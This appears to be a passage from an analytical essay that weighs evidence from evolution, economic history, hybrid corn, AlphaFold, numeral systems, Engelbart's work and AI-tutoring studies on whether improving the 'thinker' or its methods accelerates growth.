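| Step | Yudkowsky | Major transition? |
|---|---|---|
| Genes enclosed in cells | A matter of taste | Yes |
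| DNA | Meta | Yes |
| Cells with a nucleus | "Meh, so what" | Yes |
| Sex | Meta | Yes |
| Multicellular bodies | Not meta | Yes |
| Animal brains | Not meta | No |
| Humans | A new optimizer | Yes, because of language |

The two lists disagree about bodies because they are based on different tests. A dividing liver cell produces more liver cells, so it passes on something besides its genes, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted this as a new form of inheritance. Neither list ranks the steps by how much they sped up evolution, so the lists wouldn't support Yudkowsky's claim even if they agreed completely.

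In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson tried to test the claim against the fossil record. He listed five dramatic events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria at 3.5, single cells with a nucleus at 1.8, sexual ones at 1.1 (which he marked with a question mark), and animals at 0.6. Perhaps two of the five were meta-level changes by Yudkowsky's standard, and Hanson thought this was weak support for the claim.

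The gaps between these events are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years. The gap shrinks most after cells with a nucleus appear, the step Yudkowsky had dismissed. One of his readers pointed out that mitochondria gave these cells enough energy to run much larger genomes, which gave evolution more possibilities to search. But gaps between fossils are a crude measure of how fast evolution finds good designs. The title of *Should you expect more speciation after the invention of sex, or less* is a fair question that Yudkowsky's theory doesn't settle.

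### Changing the process in the laboratory

Researchers can experimentally change how a population evolves while keeping almost everything else the same. Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai did this with baker's yeast in a 2016 study. They made six populations mate every 90 generations and kept twelve others asexual. Each population started from a single clone and had an effective size of about 100,000 cells. Over roughly 1,000 generations, the sexual populations adapted significantly faster.

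DNA sequencing showed why. In an asexual population, a good mutation is stuck with whatever else is in its cell. Two good mutations in different cells compete until one disappears, and a harmful mutation can spread because it shares a cell with a good one. Mating breaks up these groups, so selection can act on each mutation more independently, which Desai described as helping evolution "multitask" (O'Donnell, 2016, *Why Sex Succeeds*). The researchers found harmful mutations that had taken over asexual populations, but none that had taken over a sexual one.

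This is good evidence that a change in how evolution works can change its pace. It doesn't show how large the net benefit of sex is in nature, where organisms have to find mates and risk catching diseases from them. Desai said that researchers still had to weigh these drawbacks. Melián, Alonso and colleagues (2012), in *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?*, note that most studies find faster evolution with sex, but that some evidence suggests the opposite.

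The experiment also found that the rate of adaptation was higher but didn't keep rising. The researchers had fixed the mating schedule, so faster adaptation didn't improve it. In the growth law dA/dt = cA^r, this is like increasing c while keeping r the same.

Yudkowsky thinks changes like sex are rare because a change that speeds up evolution also has to help its carriers within a generation or two, or they die out before the benefit arrives. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence of selection for evolvability, the ability to produce useful inherited variation. Earlier hints included a long-running experiment, described in Akst's *Evolvability, observed*, in which the most successful strains of *E. coli* were those with the most potential to adapt further.

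Barnett, Meister and Rainey provided stronger evidence in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). They kept four groups of eight bacterial lineages and required each lineage to switch, by mutation, between making a lot of cellulose and making none. When a lineage failed to switch in time, they replaced it with a copy of a successful one. In one group, the surviving lineage acquired extra copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence in a single control gene. Repeated sequences make DNA copying slip, so this gene began to mutate about 10,000 times faster, and the slips turned cellulose production on and off. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages dying at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

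So evolution can improve its own search, at least when whole lineages compete over many generations. Without the replacements, all four groups would have died out early. The improvement was fairly narrow. It mainly helped the bacteria make a change they had already made dozens of times, although they also became more likely to pick up other useful mutations.

The result also blurs the line between levels, because a few repeated letters in one gene look like an ordinary product of evolution. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which single mutations that made bacteria resistant to one antibiotic differed greatly in how easily they led to resistance to related drugs, and some did not lead to it at all. If such mutations count as meta-level changes, these changes are common and usually small.

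### Hanson's growth modes

For human history, we at least have estimates of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modelled two million years of world output as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He first added four exponential curves together, then blended three in a way that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. He also included the earlier growth of the largest animal brains for comparison.

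| What was growing | Doubling time, four curves added | Doubling time, three curves blended | Speedup over previous row, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years | |
| Foraging economy | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming economy | 860 years | 909 years | about 250 times |
| An extra mode with no clear meaning | 58 years | | |
| Industrial economy | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

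Hanson used this pattern against Yudkowsky. The three speedups are similar in size, but only the first involved a new kind of brain. If changes to the thinker matter most, that speedup should have been much larger than the other two. But estimating its size requires comparing brain size with economic output, and Hanson himself says these aren't directly comparable. We therefore can't use the table to measure the change that matters most to Yudkowsky.

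Hanson also doubted that changes in thinking caused the later two, farming and industry. Few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with farming. He thought farming began when people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. He credited industry to networks of specialists, since scientific ways of thinking had appeared before without much effect. But networks of specialists change how people search for ideas. That would fit a broad version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which the optimizer includes the way people organize their work, though it doesn't show what rewriting a brain would do.

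The growth modes fit the data well, with an average error under 2%, compared with 10% for a single curve that accelerates to infinity. However, each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple accelerating curve has only two or three. The blended model, which he preferred, also overestimated later growth. It implies that world output should have doubled from its 2000 level by about 2013, but according to Open Philanthropy, the doubling took until 2019. The two sources may not measure output in the same way.

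His forecasts for the next mode also changed. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. The May 2000 version of his paper gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the abstract of a later version mentioned days. Because there are only two or three past transitions to average over, small choices about the curve change the forecast greatly.

### Acceleration with the same minds

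Perhaps history needs no separate modes at all. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the population model that Ord describes. In it, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, everyone can use an invention once it exists, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If p is population and k is a constant, this gives

dp/dt = kp²

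which is the growth law from earlier with a returns exponent of 2.

Kremer's main estimate is that each billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to the annual growth rate. Applying this rule to his population figures shows where it works.

| Period starting | Population | Growth per year under the rule | Growth per year in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.0004% |
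| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.0045% |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.004% | 0.069% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AD 1500 | 425 million | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| AD 1960 | 3 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |

A single constant fits well over an enormous range, but in 4000 BC the population grew about 19 times faster than the rule predicts. The rule's estimates are also at least four times too low for every period Kremer lists from 5000 to 1000 BC. These errors barely affect his regressions because all these growth rates are tiny in absolute terms. They occur when farming was spreading, which is when Hanson places a transition. Kremer also found some signs of a break in 1800, and thought that people may have become more productive at research around then. His model explains the long trend without new growth modes, but farming and industry may still have sped up growth further.

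It is hard to choose between the two models from the data, because both men used much the same numbers. Hanson took his world output series from the economist Brad De Long, who built it from Kremer's population estimates. Angus Maddison's rival series does little to check the early figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison's pre-1500 figures draw heavily on the same book, by McEvedy and Jones, that Kremer used. Kremer suspected that if McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind when making their estimates, it was one of sudden jumps followed by levelling off. If so, the data would have something like Hanson's modes built in. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller pointed out that any curve can fit the data if the errors can take any form.

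Kremer's best evidence comes from comparing separate regions rather than from these world totals. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. His model predicts that the larger regions, which started with more people, would advance faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools, while the people of Flinders Island had died out.

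The chance of four inhabited regions falling into this order by luck is 1 in 24. The sample is small, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The order is less certain for population density, since estimates for Tasmania range from below the Australian figure to well above it. Still, all these people were modern humans, so technology can diverge this far without any known difference in brains.

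### Better brains or accumulated culture

People disagree in a similar way about why humans did so much better than other apes. One account is that natural selection gave humans a brain that could reason, plan and talk, and technology followed. The other is that humans copy one another so accurately that skills build up over generations, until no one person could reinvent them. Yudkowsky is closer to the first account and Chollet to the second.

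Modern brains can't be the whole explanation, because they appeared long before progress sped up. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and that technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of that time. Some researchers think that modern brains are only 40,000 years old, but even that leaves tens of thousands of years with very little progress before farming, cities and writing. Modern brains may still have been necessary, since chimpanzees had just as long and built nothing comparable. If Kremer is right, a few million people would have invented slowly however clever each of them was.

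The two accounts may also describe parts of one loop. Once people can learn useful skills from their neighbours, those whose brains learn better get more food, so accumulated culture can favour better brains. Tools would then have helped improve the thinker long before anyone understood brains, but only as fast as natural selection allowed.

Kremer's figures start a million years ago with *Homo erectus*, so they include a long period when brains were still changing. His estimate was almost the same when he used only the data after 200 BC (0.54 instead of 0.52). The acceleration therefore doesn't depend on better brains, so we can't treat a past speedup as a sign that the thinker had changed. This means history is little direct evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though it doesn't refute him, because he expects recursion to add to such acceleration.

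### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Sorting a few events after the fact makes it easy to find a pattern. If only sex and cells count as meta among Hanson's five fossil events, the chance that they would produce the two largest speedups by luck is 1 in 10. If cells are optional, as Yudkowsky allows, a supporter could claim success if sex produced the largest speedup or if sex and cells produced the two largest, and the chance of either happening by luck is 1 in 4.

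A fairer test would fix the labels before anyone looked at the rates, and would use changes that happened many times. Multicellular life evolved independently many times, and sexual species have often given rise to asexual ones, so biologists could compare how quickly related lineages adapt with and without each change. If Yudkowsky is right, gaining or losing sex should usually affect how fast lineages adapt, while becoming multicellular should mostly affect which designs appear.

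Farming also began independently in several parts of the world. Archaeologists could check whether growth jumped when farming arrived even in regions with few people, as Hanson's modes suggest, or whether it depended mainly on how many people were already there, as in Kremer's model. For human origins, ancient DNA could help date genetic changes that affect the brain. If new tools regularly followed such changes in both small and large groups, that would favour better brains as the explanation. If tools improved mainly where groups were large and in contact, and disappeared when groups became isolated, as in Tasmania, that would favour culture.

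## Did inventing better methods of invention raise growth?

Kremer's model assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something in any century. But people have found ways to make inventing easier. If methods of thinking count as part of the thinker, growth should have risen after these discoveries. The classic case is hybrid corn, which the economist Zvi Griliches called "an invention of a method of inventing" in *Hybrid Corn* (1957).

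### How hybrid corn worked and what it returned

Corn plants normally pollinate one another. To make a hybrid, a breeder fertilizes plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discards the worst each time. The resulting "inbred lines" are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores vigour, and some of the crosses yield far more than ordinary corn. The botanist G. H. Shull suggested the method in 1908, but the seed had to grow on a weak inbred parent, which made it very expensive. In 1918 Donald Jones solved the problem by crossing two hybrids, so that the seed grew on a vigorous plant.

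A hybrid that suited Iowa often didn't suit Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach 10% until after 1948 (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Seed companies entered the biggest markets first, and farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. West African farmers got hybrid corn 70 years after Iowa farmers did (Evenson and Kislev 2005, *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*).

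Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than the varieties they replaced. Moser (2021), in *Introduction*, gives Griliches's estimate of the return on the research as around 40% a year. Griliches distrusted this kind of figure because, compounded at 40% for 23 years, a dollar spent in 1910 would be worth $2,300 in 1933. Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2012), in *Recalibrating the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural R&D*, found a median return of 43% a year across 359 studies of farm research. If American public spending on farm research in 2000 compounded at that rate, its benefits by 2050 would be more than 1,600 times projected world output.

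The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that people can reinvest every gain at the same high rate. Hybrid corn research produced a large payoff from a small budget, but that does not mean the gains could keep compounding.

*The political economy of hybrid corn*, published in *Monthly Review*, argues that hybrids get too much credit even for the higher yields. Between 1937 and 1945, wheat yields rose faster than corn yields, even though wheat had no hybrids. Researchers also largely abandoned other ways of improving corn, so nobody knows how well those would have done. Eight harvests are too few to settle much, since weather and fertilizer also affect yields, but the missing comparison makes it hard to credit hybridization with the whole gain.

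### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose corn yields are rising by 1% a year. One invention raises them by 20% at once but leaves their growth rate at 1%. Another makes breeders better at their work, so yields rise by 2% a year from then on.

| Years later | Neither invention | One-time 20% rise | 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 133 | 122 |
| 50 | 164 | 197 | 269 |
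| 100 | 270 | 325 | 724 |

After ten years, the invention that gives a one-time rise still looks better. The one that speeds up growth overtakes it after about 19 years, and the gap then widens without limit.

Hybrid corn did some of both. Farmers got a one-time rise in yields when they switched, and breeders kept using the same method to produce new hybrids almost every year. But even a permanent rise in the growth rate wouldn't be an explosion. Growth keeps speeding up only if each better method of invention helps people find the next one. Jones's double cross helped people breed corn but did little to help them invent better ways of breeding.

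In Charles Jones's growth equation, a better method of invention may raise the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose the number of researchers grows steadily, technology improves by 2% a year, and a new method suddenly doubles what each researcher achieves. Growth jumps to 4%, but researchers then use up the easy ideas faster, so growth drifts back towards 2%. Technology remains more advanced than it would have been without the new method.

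How much more advanced technology ends up depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With the value of 0.25 used earlier for AI software, technology ends up 16 times as advanced as it would have been, and growth takes about 80 years to fall halfway back. With a β of 3, technology ends up only 26% more advanced, and growth falls halfway back in about seven years. Economists can describe both changes as "only a level effect", but over a few decades the 16-fold gain would be hard to tell from a permanent rise in growth.

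### Why a method runs down

Evenson and Kislev treat plant breeding as a search in which a breeder tries many crosses and keeps the best. In the simplest version of their model, most crosses are mediocre and very good ones are exponentially rare. The expected value of the best of n crosses, measured from the bottom of the range in units of the average cross, is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

That comes to 2.9 for 10 crosses, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. A machine that let breeders test ten times as many crosses would therefore give them a one-time gain of about 2.3 units. To keep improving at a steady rate, they would need further tenfold increases at regular intervals.

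The other way to keep going is what Evenson and Kislev call "recharge", in which breeders bring in new genetic material, such as wild relatives of the crop, that raises the whole range of possible results. The evidence comes from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through developing countries from the mid-1960s. International research centres employed less than 5% of the scientists involved, but 36% of the new varieties came from crosses made at the centres, and another 20% had a parent from a centre. These figures don't measure the effect on yields, but they fit the idea that a small supply of new material can make a lot of routine searching productive again.

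An AI that only runs more trials gets less and less from each one, but opening up new kinds of trial can make the search productive again. We can measure which of these a new research tool does.

### What happens when scientists get a new tool

*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) studies how the Kinect affected research. Microsoft sold the Kinect as a motion sensor for video games, but after hackers opened it to other uses, scientists had a cheap device that automated part of their work. Nobody had planned this, so researchers were unlikely to have changed direction in anticipation. The paper found that researchers produced more ideas afterwards and moved further from their earlier topics. The effect was stronger among people who had never worked on motion sensing, which looks more like recharge than like the same search done faster.

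AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a much larger test. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had published roughly 130,000 distinct shapes in about fifty years. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions for free in July 2021, and a year later its predictions covered more than 200 million proteins.

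In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that biologists who determine protein structures by experiment kept publishing them at almost exactly the same rate after AlphaFold, even though it seemed to do their job. This was partly because predictions miss how a protein changes shape when, for example, a drug binds to it. But the biologists did start using the predictions. The usual method of working out a structure from X-ray data needs a similar structure as a starting point. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the new structures that researchers solved with this method and that had no close experimental relative.

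To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024. Only about 8% already had an experimental structure, and AlphaFold added little for those. It gave the rest their first structure. The number of papers on these proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on proteins that already had an experimental structure, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Early laboratory tests that look for drugs showed no matching rise, although that estimate is noisy. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists may first have to find out what these proteins do.

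The 16 to 25% relative rise could reflect a shift of research between the two groups of proteins rather than more research overall. Few proteins had known structures before AlphaFold, but each had 9 to 18 times as many papers as a protein without one, so the two groups had roughly equal shares of the papers. If the total had stayed fixed and biologists had moved 5 of every 100 papers from one group to the other, the relative rise would have been about 22%. Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in direction, which is the safer reading.

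*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar change of direction in 245,396 experimental structures. The study of novel proteins had long been declining, but this stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied 5 million papers, patents and other records and linked AlphaFold to notably higher experimental output, especially on novel structures. Most of the gain went to experienced researchers. Hill and Stein found no rise in the field as a whole, but both findings can be true. AlphaFold users may have gained at other researchers' expense, or scientists whose output was about to rise anyway may have been more likely to adopt it.

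### AI as a general method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, applied Griliches's phrase to AI as a whole. They argued that robots mostly automate particular jobs, while deep learning could become a method of invention for almost any field with enough data. Using papers and patents, they found that machine learning research had shifted strongly towards applications since 2009. This is evidence that scientists were adopting the method, but not that they were making discoveries faster. They also expected companies to race for private control of large data sets, whereas Griliches had stressed how much corn breeders gained from exchanging their results freely.

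Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of science in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI can't account for all of the threefold difference, since ambitious scientists with large teams are more likely both to try new tools and to publish a lot. The narrowing seems to conflict with the AlphaFold results. One explanation is that AI draws scientists to topics with plentiful data, and AlphaFold made data plentiful for proteins that hardly anyone had studied.

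None of these studies measures economic growth. They count papers, structures and citations, and a scientist can write more papers without making more progress.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tries to measure progress by dividing the growth rate of something that improves over time, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. The paper calls the result research productivity.

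The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Research productivity had fallen by the same factor. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. In corn breeding, it fell by about 6% a year or more between 1969 and 2009, long after hybrids had taken over, with the exact rate depending on which research is counted.

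These falls happened while researchers' tools were getting far better. Chip designers had primitive software in 1971 and later gained the self-improving loop that Naam described at Intel. If better methods of invention matter so much, why did each researcher achieve so much less?

Better methods of invention may barely matter for growth. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. The industrial research laboratory, modern statistics and the computer all arrived in that time, and none produced a lasting jump in the growth rate. This is hard to reconcile with the view that each improvement in how people think speeds up everything that depends on it.

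Better methods may instead have kept growth from slowing. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, already includes whatever help the tools gave. If design software had made each chip engineer five times as productive by 2014, then without it the industry would have needed about 90 times as many engineers as in 1971, instead of 18 times. The measured fall in research productivity would be the same whether the software had helped by a factor of five or not at all, because the measure doesn't track how hard the remaining problems had become.

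In chip-making, at least, design software must have mattered a great deal, because no team of engineers could lay out a billion transistors by hand. Without it, progress would have slowed or stopped. Researchers also find an effect where they can compare people or topics that got a new method with others that didn't, as with the Kinect and AlphaFold. The long decline in work on novel proteins stopped when AlphaFold arrived but hasn't clearly reversed, which is what we'd expect if new methods mostly offset declines.

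The claim that methods barely matter is hard to defend, but that doesn't mean they account for most of the steady growth. Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s, which may have done more to keep growth steady than any tool did. National growth figures don't show how much each contributed, because the number of researchers grew while methods improved.

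These methods did little to improve themselves, which is the important point for the dispute over self-improvement. Hybrid breeding produced corn, and the Kinect produced studies of motion. AlphaFold comes closer to a closed loop. It was trained on experimental structures and now helps biologists solve more difficult ones, which can be used to train its successors. But biologists still solve about as many structures a year as before, so any gain from this loop must come from choosing more informative proteins. Each new structure also still requires an experiment.

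## How far writing, notation and computers have improved human thinking

Writing and written arithmetic are better candidates than hybrid corn or AlphaFold for tools that have already improved the thinker, because they help with nearly every subject rather than just one. Such a tool could store what people would otherwise have to remember, make the steps of a problem easier, or change its users' brains.

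### Memory outside the head

Very few people can work out 427 × 784 in their heads, but most people who went to school can do it on paper. Nielsen (2015) remarks in a set of slides that this is strange, since the person has gained only some wood pulp and graphite. The written method looks like this:

- 427 × 4 = 1,708
- 427 × 80 = 34,160
- 427 × 700 = 298,900
- Total: 334,768

Someone multiplying 427 by 784 mentally has to remember 1,708 while working out 34,160, and then remember both while working out 298,900. With a pencil, the hardest single step is multiplying two digits and adding the carry. Nielsen's harder example, 721,269,127 × 422,599,421, takes 81 of these small multiplications instead of 9, but none of them is more difficult, so a bigger problem on paper mostly takes more time rather than more memory.

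Engelbart (1962) argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that a mind can take only small steps, and that aids to thought break a large problem into steps of that size. Words can help even without paper. In Engelbart's example, a shepherd who can count needs to remember only the number 27, while one who can't count would have to remember what each of the 27 sheep looks like.

### One multiplication in two notations

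Writing something down helps more in some notations than in others. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, compared number systems by what a reader can see on the page and what the reader has to remember. In an Arabic numeral, the shape of a digit gives its value from 0 to 9, and its position gives the power of ten. The ancient Greeks used a separate letter for each combination of value and power. They wrote 3 as γ, 30 as λ and 300 as τ, so readers had to remember that all three involve a 3.

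Here is 73 × 27 in both notations:

| Part of the calculation | Arabic | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Seventy times twenty | 70 × 20 = 1,400 | ο × κ = ͵αυ |
| Seventy times seven | 70 × 7 = 490 | ο × ζ = υϟ |
| Three times twenty | 3 × 20 = 60 | γ × κ = ξ |
| Three times seven | 3 × 7 = 21 | γ × ζ = κα |
| Total | 1,971 | ͵αϡοα |

Zhang and Norman divide each of the four small multiplications into five steps: find the powers of ten, add them, find the values of the digits, multiply those values, and attach the power of ten to the result. With Arabic numerals, the positions of the digits on the page handle the first, second and fifth steps, so only two are mental. (The paper lists the fourth step here instead of the fifth, apparently by mistake.) With Greek numerals, all five are mental. The four multiplications therefore take 8 mental steps with Arabic numerals and 20 with Greek.

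A skilled Greek could have skipped some of these steps by memorizing the products of the letters. But the 27 letters for numbers up to 900 have 378 products to memorize, compared with 45 for the digits from 1 to 9.

This is a count of steps rather than a timed experiment, so it doesn't show that Arabic numerals make people two and a half times faster. It also leaves out other tools, such as the counting board. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, nobody did arithmetic with Roman numerals. People moved counters on a board and used the numerals to write down the answer. Adding on such a board is quite easy. Arabic numerals let people calculate and keep records with the same marks, which is useful, but a smaller gain than Zhang and Norman's opening contrast between 73 × 27 and LXXIII × XXVII suggests.

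People who train long enough on an abacus can learn to calculate in their heads by imagining one, but the benefit may be limited to arithmetic. Some researchers have found that these people also do better at schoolwork or reasoning, while others have found an improvement only in arithmetic.

### What learning to read does to the brain

The best evidence that a tool can change the brain comes from Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*. They scanned the brains of 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In the scanner, the volunteers heard speech and looked at writing, faces, houses, tools and chequered patterns.

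In better readers, part of the left fusiform cortex, on the underside of the brain, responded more strongly to writing. Their visual areas also responded more strongly in general, as did an area that processes the sounds of speech. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. However, the part of the fusiform cortex that had become more responsive to writing responded slightly less to faces.

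The researchers compared existing groups, so differences in schooling and income could explain some of the results. The people who learned as adults make this less of a concern, because many of them also grew up without schooling. A bigger limitation is that the scans measured how strongly brain areas respond, which we can't convert into a gain in reasoning or invention.

The study fits Yudkowsky's point that a brain can rewire itself while its rules for learning stay the same. Learning to read changes what those rules produce in the reader's brain, but the babies of literate parents are born no better prepared to read than other babies.

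### Engelbart's plan

Engelbart wanted to improve thinking deliberately instead of waiting for useful tools to turn up. He wrote his 1962 report for the US Air Force while working at the Stanford Research Institute in California. It treats a trained person and that person's aids as a single system with five parts:

- the human, with ordinary senses, muscles and mental abilities
- artifacts, which include pencils and computers
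- language, meaning the concepts people use to model the world and the symbols they attach to them
- methodology, or the procedures people follow to solve problems
- training, which makes people skilled enough to benefit from the rest

Engelbart doubted that intelligence limited a person's effectiveness. He thought the whole system was poorly organized, and that an improvement anywhere in it would set off improvements elsewhere. By 1962, passenger jets were nearly 40 times as fast as a horse, and he saw no reason why the gains in effectiveness shouldn't be as large as the gains in travel since horses and sailing boats.

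His colleagues joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". He rejected the term at first, because he hoped only to match people's existing intelligence better to their problems. He later accepted it, provided that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system and not to the person alone. In this sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries. Chollet made nearly the same claim 55 years later.

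Engelbart tested how much a simple tool matters by tying a pencil to a brick and copying out a passage. The writing was slower and less precise, he had to make the letters larger to hurry, and doing it twice tired his arm. He then asked how civilization would have developed if this had been the best pencil anyone could make. Records would have been harder to keep, so commerce and government would have taken different forms, and fewer people would have bothered with long calculations or carefully reasoned arguments.

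The test shows only that a heavy pencil is hard to write with. The rest is speculation, though it is plausible that people do less of any thinking that becomes more tiring. The test also illustrates why Engelbart cared about small improvements. Writing is part of so many larger tasks that making it easier or harder affects all of them. Nielsen gives the modern example of Scrivener, a word processor whose main feature is keeping an author's research notes separate from the draft. But he thinks Engelbart overlooked motivation, since a committed person with bad tools often does better than an uncommitted one with great tools.

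Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to reach the next ones, so he chose computer programming as the first task to improve. By building tools for programmers, his team would be able to build its next tools faster. *Augmenting Human Intellect* calls this the "basic regenerative feature" of the research.

By the late 1960s, Engelbart's laboratory had put the plan into practice. Each workstation had a screen, a keyboard, a mouse and a five-key handset for typing with one hand. The workstations shared a computer reserved for his staff, who stored their private and common files on it. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

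### Why the laboratory didn't pull ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky both tried to explain why such a promising loop, the closest real case to UberTool, came to so little. Hanson observed that the tools hadn't seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. (He added that Engelbart never expected to take over the world.)

Yudkowsky guessed that a computer gave its user a 10% advantage and that little of it was reinvested in better tools. He believed Engelbart had underestimated how much thinking happens out of sight. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Editing software doesn't help with the rest of the work, coming up with good sentences and arguments, which Yudkowsky says often happens in the shower.

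He also pointed out that a small laboratory gets most of its progress from outside. If its own staff produce 1% of the advances it uses, making them 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Engelbart's team had a gain k far below 1 because, even if it had kept its tools secret, it would still have depended on the rest of the world for chips, programming languages and nearly everything else.

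These numbers are only illustrations. When Hanson objected to the 10%, he also asked whether Yudkowsky believed it even for making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied about office work and didn't answer that question. Engelbart had chosen programming because faster programmers could build better tools for programming. It is hard to believe that a programmer with a screen, a text editor and instant access to the team's files was only 10% faster than one with punched cards.

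If the tools were that good, it is harder to explain why the laboratory didn't pull ahead. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights and that the gains spread through leaks, shared standards and trade. This fits the history of the mouse, which became universal through other companies' products. Yudkowsky accepted much of Hanson's explanation, and said that a group with a useful tool can either keep a 10% advantage for its own people or sell the same advantage to everyone else.

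Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what would have changed the outcome for Engelbart's laboratory. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind could have taken over more and more of the work the laboratory got from outside. Hanson expected a team of AIs to depend on outsiders much as a human team does. The example of Engelbart's laboratory doesn't show who was right, because its tools never did the inventing and it ran out of money. One reader of the debate thought Engelbart had succeeded anyway, because the whole world had carried out his plan by building today's computers and internet.

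Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, estimates that office workers took 20 years to begin adopting Engelbart's innovations, and that society as a whole took 40. Sitaker, a programmer, reports that he could look up almost anything and check a claim about word frequencies in four minutes. By the speeds he gives, his laptop could multiply roughly 250,000 times as fast as Stretch, a leading IBM computer of 1961. But he still worked out new ideas with typed notes, pencil and paper, much as he would have done in 1962. This is one person's experience, but it matches Yudkowsky's point that the gains were smallest in the part of thinking that produces new ideas.

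### Do AI assistants strengthen their users?

AI assistants can help with some of the work that Engelbart's tools left to the user, because they produce sentences, arguments and code. People often do better work with an assistant, but they may be no better at thinking, or even worse, when they work without it. Several experiments have measured people's performance with an assistant separately from their ability without one.

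*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a study of nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey during mathematics practice. Some students used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, some used a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the group without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

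*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result for 52 mostly junior software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they weren't significantly faster at the task. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did much better on the quiz than people who let the assistant write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

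An AI assistant can also teach well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. Their typical gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the lesson took less time. The instructors had carefully designed the tutor to take students through each problem one step at a time. The students took the test soon after each lesson, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered later.

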